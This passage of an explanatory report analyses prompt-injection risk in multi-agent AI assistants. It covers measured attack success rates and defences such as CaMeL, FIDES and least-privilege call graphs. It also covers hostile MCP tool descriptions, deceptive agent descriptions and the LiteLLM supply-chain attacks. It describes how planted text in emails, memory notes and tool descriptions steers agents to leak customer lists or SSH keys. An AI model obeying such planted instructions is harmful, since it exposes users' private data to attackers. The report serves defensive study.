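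### Rates in developers' reports

Developers publish some success rates for individual injection attempts in system cards, which report test results for a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without two safeguards. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and "auto mode" adds a classifier that can block the resulting tool call. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models' extended reasoning was switched on in all of these tests.

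| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 (probes) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 (probes) |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

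The improvement over Opus 4.8 is large, but Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. The low rate in the coding test is partly due to the attacker having optimised its texts against earlier models rather than Opus 5. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the zero result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios at 95% confidence. Robustness also varies between models from the same developer. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and in 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5.

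The same card compares developers on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These were stock attacks that had worked on several models, so the comparison shares the weakness of any static test. Gray Swan keeps the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's attack success rates within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company's exposure therefore depends heavily on which model it chooses.

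*Securing Multi-Agent Systems* (Roshan and Nagesh, 2026), a study published by Google, tested written security rules by adding about 500 tokens of guidelines to every subagent of a coding assistant. The failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60% in more than 150 single-turn attacks, and from 75.00% to 46.88% (24 failures to 15) in 32 multi-turn attacks. Attackers needed more turns to succeed against the hardened version, and they adapted by presenting the harmful request as ordinary coding work, much as the injected calendar policy passed as office routine.

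### A hundred attempts

An attacker who fails can write again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad 1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

If each attempt is independent, a defence that stops 99% of hostile emails would more likely than not let through at least one out of 100. An attacker would have an even chance of getting one through after 69 attempts.

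Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks got past that model's defences 4.7% of the time in a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would rise from 4.7% to 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 without safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded.

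The pattern makes sense if scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ scenarios. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k .$$

In the extreme case where attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the other 99%, the average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but repeating the attack a hundred times doesn't increase the share of scenarios in which it succeeds. This is good news for most companies, but a company whose assistant matches a weak scenario is in much more danger than the average suggests.

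Two other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure raises $p$ over time, so using the initial $p$ in the formula can understate the risk. An injection that works against one company's assistant will probably also work against others with the same model and a similar setup. Anthropic warns that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker need not choose a target.

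### What lower rates are worth

A defence that sometimes fails can still save a great deal of work. Suppose the office assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, each as effective as an average attempt in Anthropic's coding test. About 70 would succeed at the rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, compared with about two at the rate for Opus 5 with probes. If staff need two days to trace and repair each compromise, the work falls from 140 working days to four. The attacker also has to send about 556 emails for each success, up from 14.

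Most current attackers are probably less skilled than the ones in these tests. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. The companies found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, and some serious attacks, including complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a limited part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

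How much this helps depends on the attacker and on the harm. Sending 556 emails costs almost nothing, so the main deterrent is the chance that someone notices the failed attempts, which David C suggests watching for. Having fewer incidents to repair helps only when the harm can be repaired. With two incidents a year, staff can clean up a false note in shared memory, but a single successful attack is enough to give a stranger the customer list permanently.

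## Can system design close the remaining attack paths?

A company that can't rely on its models to refuse every injected instruction can still limit what happens when a model follows one. Ordinary software carries out the tool calls, so it can also block them, and nothing written in the supplier's email can change its rules.

### Three routes and two exits

The supplier's email can lead to the customer list by three main routes. The orchestrator can pass the request to the mailer, it can pass the request to the coder, or the assistant can store a false note that the supplier receives the list every quarter and have the mailer act on it months later.

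The company could check the reader's messages and block any request to send company data to an outsider. It could also check the mailer's outgoing mail or the coder's network traffic. In the table, every check is assumed to be error-free.

| What the company checks | Orchestrator to mailer | Shared memory to a later task | Coder's network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's messages | Closed | Open | Closed |
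| Mailer's outgoing mail | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Outgoing mail and the coder's traffic | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The check on the reader doesn't block the memory route because the reader only reports a supposed fact about the supplier and requests nothing. The reader has no part in the task by the time the orchestrator acts on the note, so the check never runs. The check on the mailer stops both emails but not the upload. Both gaps fit the claim by Yang and colleagues that local protection doesn't guarantee that an attack path is closed.

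Checking both exits closes all three routes, along with any other route that ends at the mailer or the coder, including routes nobody has thought of. This is valuable because routes multiply much faster than exits. If $n$ agents can all message one another, the number of routes between two given agents that visit no agent twice is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\frac{(n-2)!}{(n-2-k)!},$$

which is 16 for five agents and 109,601 for ten. Nobody could inspect them one by one, but a system of ten agents might still have only two or three ways to send data out.

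The company does need to find every exit, including the web addresses that the reader opens.

The main difficulty with an exit check is distinguishing legitimate requests from hostile ones. In an attack, the mail server receives the customer list and an address, just as it would if the finance director had asked the assistant to send the list to a new auditor. The company can refuse all such emails, including legitimate ones, or ask an employee about each one. A better check requires a record of who chose the recipient. CaMeL and FIDES are two designs that keep this record and check it before the tool runs.

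### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. That pattern splits an agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the morning's mail. The planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the mail, has it summarised and sends the summary to Julie. An interpreter runs the program and stores the mail in a variable that the planning model never sees. The program gets the summary from a quarantined model, which reads the mail but has no tools. If the supplier's email contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the quarantined model can at worst write a misleading summary.

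The interpreter also tracks where every value came from and what those sources permit. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a security policy. For example, a policy can forbid sending text derived from private data to anyone who lacks permission to read that data.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the plan the program takes. For example, if the plan forwards invoices to the finance department, a stranger can trigger the forwarding by sending something that looks like an invoice, but can't add a step that sends the customer list elsewhere.

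Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values used in the plan. If the employee asks the agent to reply to whatever address a document gives, the attacker can choose the address without changing the plan. CaMeL's policies exist for such cases, so its protection depends on someone writing them correctly.

CaMeL's security also depends on its interpreter. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that the interpreter misses some indirect influences. A variable can keep its trusted status even though an untrusted condition determined its value, particularly when the program skips the branch that would have changed it. They also found that retries after a failure can leak information, because an attacker can learn something from which attempts the policy blocks. Developers could fix these implementation faults without abandoning the design.

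### When one agent's data becomes another's request

CaMeL protects one agent, but its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each using GPT-5.2 and its own copy of CaMeL. The user asks the system to summarize the job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

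The database agent and the orchestrator both follow their original plans. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treats the attacker's instruction as trusted and adds an email to the plan. The data leaks even though each agent followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted.

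The paper proves that this weakness is general in systems where a parent agent calls child agents as tools. It assumes that, for any two tools an agent has, some request will make the agent call one and pass its result to the other. Calling another agent counts as using a tool. If an agent that can read untrusted data has a child, some request will make it put that data into the child's instructions. If it has a parent, the parent can receive the data and put it into its next instruction to the same agent. In both cases, untrusted text can shape a plan. The proof shows that vulnerable requests exist, not that they are common, which is consistent with the finding that applying CaMeL to each agent let through only 0.2% of attacks.

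The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels: one for the instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and one for variables, which that model can't read. For example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to "send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content" and pass the recipient and the content as variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the record of each variable's origin when it passes the variable to another agent.

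With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 injected tasks succeeded on any of the five models. The improvement was largest for GPT-4.1, where attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks without CaMeL and 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent. All these tests ran without security policies, so they show that the attacks did not change the agents' plans, but not whether the policies would stop an agent from sending private data to an address supplied in a variable.

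On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some runs, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or period, and its parent's program continued anyway.

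Local protection was enough in one of the paper's other tests, against an attack called OMNI-Leak. The attack needs a database agent to read hostile text in a public database and then make an extra query to a private one. With CaMeL on each agent, the attack failed in all five trials because the database agent couldn't add the query to its plan. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' claim. A local defence can close a path if every route has to pass through it, but the defender has to show that every route does.

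For the office assistant, multi-CaMeL would close the attack path through the orchestrator's messages. Its proof covers only systems in which each agent has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. It doesn't cover shared memory, so defending against the supplier's false note would require a separate defence that preserves the record of the note's origin when the note is stored.

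### Labels that stay with the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches a label to every piece of data. The label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If the agent computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new label combines the old ones:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y .$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means that the restrictions on both inputs apply to the result. If either input is untrusted, so is the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read $x$, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read $y$, only Ben and Carla may read something made from both.

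FIDES checks the labels before each tool call under two main policies. One permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The other permits data to be sent only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. If the customer list carries a label that restricts it to employees, the second policy stops the agent from sending it to the supplier, however convincing the email is. Used alone, the second policy limits what the attacker can learn but still lets the attacker influence what the agent does.

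Because labels are combined so cautiously, everything an agent writes after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted, and the policies may block the rest of its work. FIDES therefore hides a tool result in a variable whenever adding it to the context would lower the context's trust. The agent can pass the variable to a tool unread, or read it and accept tighter restrictions from then on.

The agent can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the variable. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, which is too short to hold an instruction. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A stranger can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't make the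 agent use a different tool.

The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which prevents protected data from flowing directly to places where an outsider can read it but doesn't prevent indirect leaks. For example, if the agent opens a web page only when a secret has a certain value, someone who observes the visit learns the value. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would in effect forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private. They also assume that the user's messages, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

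FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces. After misjudged cases were removed, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without policy checks. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data mainly helped the agent finish more tasks with the checks in place.

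The zero result also depends partly on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, but a company would not have a list of the fields attackers would use. If it wrongly labeled the text of calendar invitations as trusted, an attacker could put instructions there and the policies would allow the resulting actions.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack. The last column gives the percentage for which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds in its tool results.

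| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks | Tasks where data determines the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o struggled to use variables. OpenAI's o1 model used variables better, raising travel task completion from 41% to 68%. A stronger model won't recover every lost task. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks them because prompt injections work the same way.

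### Reading less and asking less

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. In practice, even an unprotected agent needs the user's approval for most consequential actions in products such as GitHub Copilot. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without any approval.

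With the o3-mini model on AgentDojo, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks unaided. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and its successor, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. Prudentia tells the planning model which policies apply, so the model can avoid opening a variable when doing so would block a later step. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but finished slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

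Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving individual actions. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten. But if the user endorses an email without noticing a hostile instruction in it, the agent will trust that instruction too, and the user won't have the chance to catch it when approving individual actions.

In a second test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. The user had asked the agent only to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written. The office assistant's work depends much more on reading untrusted input.

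Reading order matters for the same reason. *Conflux* (2026) starts from the rule that each additional source an agent reads can only shrink its set of permitted actions. A planner can therefore schedule a sensitive action before the agent opens an untrusted document, or have a separate copy of the agent read the document in isolation. For example, the office assistant could send the finance director's file to the auditor before opening the morning's mail. The formal results apply to plans in a declared format and don't show that a language model will find good plans.

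*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to whole teams of agents. A language model marks steps with labels such as "sensitive read" or "external send", and fixed rules carry the labels along the messages between agents. The system holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the full chain. On four benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. Between 89% and 92% of harmless tasks still finished, compared with 94% to 97% without the defence. Checking a harmful workflow took 3.7 extra model calls and 8.8 seconds.

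When Dai and colleagues disguised the harmful requests with four known jailbreak techniques, the average attack success rate rose to between 19.1% and 32.3%. SafeFlow's rules are deterministic, but they act on labels that a model chose after reading the attacker's words. Using a model to choose labels makes SafeFlow easier than FIDES to add to an existing system, but it also means SafeFlow can't offer the same guarantee.

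### Which agent may call which

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system has only the authority it needs for its task. In a multi-agent system, that authority can include calling other agents. An orchestrator asked to summarize the morning's mail needs to call the reader, but not the coder or the mailer.

ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to each task. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), it first generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents and a context-dependent rule for each call. It then blocks any call that falls outside the graph or breaks its rule. For the summary, the graph would not include calls to the coder, so if a forged error message told the orchestrator to run a file, ControlValve would block the call. If the user had asked for replies to the mail, the graph would have to permit calls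 to the mailer. Protection would then depend on the rule, which could perhaps allow replies only to the original sender and without attachments.

A model could instead judge whether each message between agents fits the user's task, but a hijacking attempt can get past such a judge by looking relevant. ControlValve avoids this problem for calls outside its graph, but its protection for permitted calls depends on the quality of the generated rules. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, distinguish two requirements for an AI system: completeness (it works as intended when nobody attacks it) and security (it resists an attacker). A graph with too many arrows fails on security, and one with too few fails on completeness. The right graph can also change during a task, when the orchestrator has a good reason to replan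 or someone adds an agent.

ControlValve also checks calls but not memory. If the orchestrator reads the supplier's false note and then calls the mailer as part of a permitted task, the call matches the graph. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, a defence that checks the links through memory instead.

SEAgent, the framework in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), builds its graph while the system runs, adding an arrow whenever an agent calls a tool, receives a result, reads from a database or contacts another agent. In one example, a user asks a text-message agent to read a new message, and that agent then contacts a settings agent, which tries to uninstall an app. SEAgent blocks the attempt because the graph connects it to a request only to read a message. Each graph covers one round of execution, so a later graph could show that the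 orchestrator had read shared memory, but it would need additional provenance to show that the note came from the supplier's email.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two plans for the same task can require different permissions, so restricting permissions after the agent has chosen a plan may be too late. For example, to tell a customer that an order has shipped, the office assistant could have the coder search the full customer file, or it could reply to the customer's last email without using the file. The paper also distinguishes identifying a recipient from authorising one. An email from a supplier can help the assistant find the right address for someone the user has already approved, but it can't add a new person to the approved recipients.

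### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The rule needs no labels or special interpreter.

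The office assistant's reader breaks the rule because it opens strangers' mail, has access to the inbox and can send data out through web addresses. The company could move web browsing to a separate agent with no access to private data. The mailer and the coder have private data and a way to send it out, but neither opens strangers' mail. After this change, each agent would appear to satisfy the rule, but the supplier's email could still reach the mailer through the orchestrator.

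To prevent this, the company has to treat any message derived from the email as untrusted input. The mailer then has all three properties and needs supervision. Applied this way, the rule works like a coarse version of FIDES's labels, marking whole sessions instead of individual values. This makes it easy to explain and check during design, but it blocks or delays more legitimate work. The rule also focuses on the most damaging combination, so an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete files might delete the wrong ones, even without access to any secrets.

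### Four controls on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested several partial controls together. Their system analyses financial documents with an orchestrator and five specialist agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They defined 14 attack routes and wrote 50 hostile texts for each. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its intended role, for example by leaking data, skipping a compliance check or passing on corrupted results.

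The design adds four controls. Agents sign each message and attach a record of who contributed to it. A filter checks the format, length and content of each agent's inputs and outputs. The infrastructure limits each agent to the tools its role requires. A monitor looks for unusual communication patterns.

| Control | Through user input | Through tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
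|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Communication monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Used alone, each control left at least one kind of attack succeeding at least 22% of the time, which supports Yang and colleagues' claim. Limiting tools stopped every attempt to call a tool outside an agent's role, but it had no effect on attacks between agents, which could misuse permitted tools or corrupt results. Signing messages had no effect on hostile tool results, because the agent that reads them is genuine and signs what it writes.

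For the same reason, signatures don't clearly explain why attacks between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy say that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But in the response poisoning attack, a genuine agent includes the hostile text in its own message and would sign that message like any other. The attached record of contributors may account for the improvement, but they didn't test it separately.

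Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging their category results, weighted by the number of routes in each, gives about 31% before and 3.2% after, so the 4.2% figure is somewhat uncertain. The controls added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content.

The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reports the highest rate among them for each route. Newer models would probably start from a lower rate. But the researchers refined the hostile texts against the agents' written instructions, not against the four controls, and an attacker who knew about the filter could look for wording that gets past it. Fifty texts per route are also too few to show that a route is closed, because even if none succeeded, the true success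 rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

A remaining success rate of 4.2% across 700 attempts means about 29 attacks succeeded. The controls made attacks much harder but didn't close the paths. Limiting tools comes closest, because the system refuses calls to tools outside an agent's role, whatever the hostile text contains.

### What remains open

The hardest case for all these designs is a task in which untrusted text has to determine the action. When an employee asks the office assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the right actions depend on the contents of the emails, so CaMeL can't write the full plan in advance. FIDES can let the emails determine which action the assistant takes from a short list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an invoice or sending a standard reply. This works if the company can list the acceptable actions and each is harmless enough for a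 stranger to trigger, but not if the employee expects the assistant to handle whatever comes up.

An attacker can also put false content into a permitted field. If the supplier's email gives the wrong bank account, the quarantined model may copy it accurately into a payment form. The assistant has used the right tools in the right order, but the money still goes to the attacker. A policy can require the account number to come from the company's own records, but someone has to update those records when a real supplier changes banks. Summaries are harder to protect, because no policy on tool calls can establish that a summary is true. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only altered text as successes, because FIDES doesn't aim to stop them.

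Policies themselves can be wrong. An employee may give the customer list a label that permits suppliers to read it, or the company may forget to update the list of readers when a contract ends. The software will then enforce the mistaken policy. Testing with known attacks may not reveal the mistake, which is one reason *Conflux* distinguishes a benchmark result from a proof that a system confines its agents.

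Some effects never pass through a check. Yang and colleagues note that defences based on information flow are strongest when every relevant message and tool call passes through the monitor, and that covert channels and unmediated side effects are harder to control. For example, the coder may be unable to open a network connection but able to write a file that a backup service later copies to an outside server. The company doesn't know data can leave this way, because the coder's tool appears only to write local files. Any guarantee about a tool therefore depends on how accurately the company has described what the tool can do.

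Finally, most of these systems send the cases they can't decide to a person. Kolluri and colleagues counted no successful attacks on AgentDojo partly because they assumed that a person would notice and refuse any action that came from an injection. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without looking carefully. Sending fewer requests and showing where the data came from should both help. But the remaining requests are the ones the software couldn't resolve, and an attacker can write the email so that the resulting request looks like the others the employee has approved that day.

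## What changes when tools, data sources and agents are open?

The exit checks that protect the customer list work only if the company knows every way data can leave the office assistant. In an open system, these exits keep changing because employees connect new tools and data sources, outside developers update them, and agents may call other agents that nobody at the company has examined.

### What an agent reads before it calls anything

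The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer offers tools through a server. When the company connects the assistant to that server, the assistant's software requests a list of the tools, which gives each one's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The software usually copies this list into the model's context so that the model can choose a tool and fill in the inputs. If the server later sends a notice that the list has changed, the software can fetch the new one.

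Connecting a tool can run harmful code before any model has read the tool's description. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, and software starts them by executing a command. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that the part of Anthropic's MCP software that starts these servers ran any command it received. The flaw affected LiteLLM, open-source software that lets programs call models from many companies through one interface. Its developers said an attacker needed a valid key to reach the flaw, and they limited the affected feature to administrators.

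A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes programs, for a procedure such as filling in an expense form. At first the agent's context holds only the skill's name and a short description. If these seem to fit the task, the agent opens the full instructions and follows them.

Agents can also advertise themselves to other agents. Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a remote agent publishes an Agent Card with its name, description, address and skills. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, write the plan that an orchestrator produces as

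$$\pi = p(x, D),$$

where $x$ is the user's request and $D$ is the set of descriptions of the available agents. These descriptions enter the planner's context word for word, and nothing separates them from its own instructions. An outsider who writes one of them can influence every plan, including plans that never use the outsider's agent.

CaMeL and FIDES offer little protection here, because their planning models must read the tool descriptions to write a plan.

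### A proof that expires

Suppose the company has closed the pair of incoming email and leaked customer list by checking the mailer, the coder and the reader. The next day, an employee connects a translation tool that runs on another firm's server. If the orchestrator asks the tool to translate the customer list, the call sends the list to that firm. The three checks still work, but none covers this call, so the pair is no longer closed.

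Let $G$ be yesterday's graph of the system and $G'$ the graph with the new tool. Every old route still exists, so

$$P_G(e,h) \subseteq P_{G'}(e,h).$$

Closure is a claim about all routes in the graph, so a proof of it still holds after the company removes a tool, provided that the tool wasn't acting as a check. Adding a tool safely requires a new argument, because the old proof doesn't cover the routes the tool creates. A new tool tends to add entry points as well as an exit, since its description and its results both bring in outside text.

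A changed permission can open an attack route even if the list of tools and agents stays the same. If the coder gains access to a code-hosting site to download libraries, it may also be able to upload files there. A new agent with no dangerous tools can still invalidate a proof. The proof for multi-CaMeL assumes that each agent has one parent, so it doesn't cover an agent that takes requests from both the orchestrator and the coder.

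Yang and colleagues therefore treat membership as part of a system's security state. Some defences let agents vote and tolerate a certain share of malicious voters. Suppose that 2 of 10 agents are malicious and the defence works as long as the share stays below one third. If the attacker can add $s$ agents, the share becomes

$$\frac{2+s}{10+s},$$

which reaches one third with just two additions. The defence's guarantee means little without rules on who may join and how much trust a new agent inherits.

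### Hostile descriptions

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated attacks through tool descriptions. It built an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers, whose description included instructions for the model to read private files, including SSH keys (which give access to other computers), and pass their contents as an extra input without telling the user. The coding assistant Cursor followed these instructions. Its approval window showed only a simplified version of the call, so the user had little chance of noticing that it contained the files' contents.

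Invariant Labs also demonstrated what it called a rug pull, in which a server presents a harmless tool description for approval and replaces it later. In another demonstration, a hostile tool's description contained an instruction to send all mail to the attacker's address. The agent followed it when using a genuine mail tool from a different server, so the attack worked without the user having to call the hostile tool.

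Software can store a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each tool's description and ask for approval again if the hash changes. This won't detect a server that changes what the tool does but keeps the same description.

Yu and colleagues studied worker descriptions that steer the planner without an obviously malicious order. They built a system with workers for web retrieval, video analysis and code execution, and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. In each attack they changed only one worker's description. Their eight strategies distorted how the planner divided the task, which worker it chose for each part, or what it asked the worker to do.

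In the worst cases among the eight strategies, task success fell from 84.31% to 37.25%, or average token use and running time rose by about 112%. The workers carried out a bad plan as instructed. These results show sabotage and waste rather than data theft, but the attacker only needed to have a description on the list.

Despite the paper's title, the altered descriptions contained nothing false about the worker, so testing the worker's advertised abilities wouldn't reveal the alterations. In the office assistant, a translation agent's description might accurately list its languages and then recommend that other agents rewrite every email before sending it for translation. Yu and colleagues call such text "written as documentation but consumed as instruction".

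A malicious agent's description wouldn't stand out by its style. Yu and colleagues used a language model to examine 32,000 agent descriptions from three public marketplaces, GPT Store, Coze and Baidu Wenxin. At least 23.35% contained material beyond the agent's function, inputs, outputs and conditions of use, such as claims of unlimited ability or remarks addressed to a planner. At least 89.73% didn't specify the inputs. Google and Amazon review agents before listing them on their cloud marketplaces, but according to Yu and colleagues, they check the implementation and its compliance and have no rule against descriptions that claim broad coverage or high reliability.

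Their defence, DescGuard, rewrites a worker's description before the planner receives it. It removes emphasis, keeps only statements about the worker's own function, inputs, outputs and conditions, and deletes advice about planning or other workers. It removes unlimited claims of ability instead of toning them down, and never fills in missing details. In their tests, performance returned to near normal. DescGuard doesn't limit what data the planner later sends to the worker, so the company would still need to check the call itself.

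### Two attacks on one package

Malicious code in a software package runs directly, with whatever authority the surrounding program has, so it doesn't have to influence a model as a hostile description does. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a company could have received a malicious version without choosing to use the package.

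The March attack began with a security scanner called Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers changed version labels in Trivy's GitHub component on 19 March to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM used Trivy to check its code. The attackers obtained a token for publishing to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and on 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly, bypassing its normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to an outside server.

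The discovery owed a lot to luck. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch installed the package, and his computer soon ran out of memory. Snyk attributes this to a bug in the malware, which ran whenever Python started but also started Python itself, so it kept launching new copies.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, whereas LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The longer period is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would mean almost 3,000 a minute, well above the package's usual total of about 1,700 a minute. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and its components, were safe because the image specified exact versions.

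LiteLLM replaced its credentials and, according to its *v1.83.0*, paused releases for a week while it rebuilt the release pipeline from scratch. The new pipeline used short-lived publishing credentials instead of a permanent token, and LiteLLM began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM could not retrieve the data the malware had already taken. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

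The October attack went through the rebuilt pipeline. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to the company's internal platform for running agents. Staff quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's rights, so the platform, like Tymshare's compiler, had far more authority than its job required.

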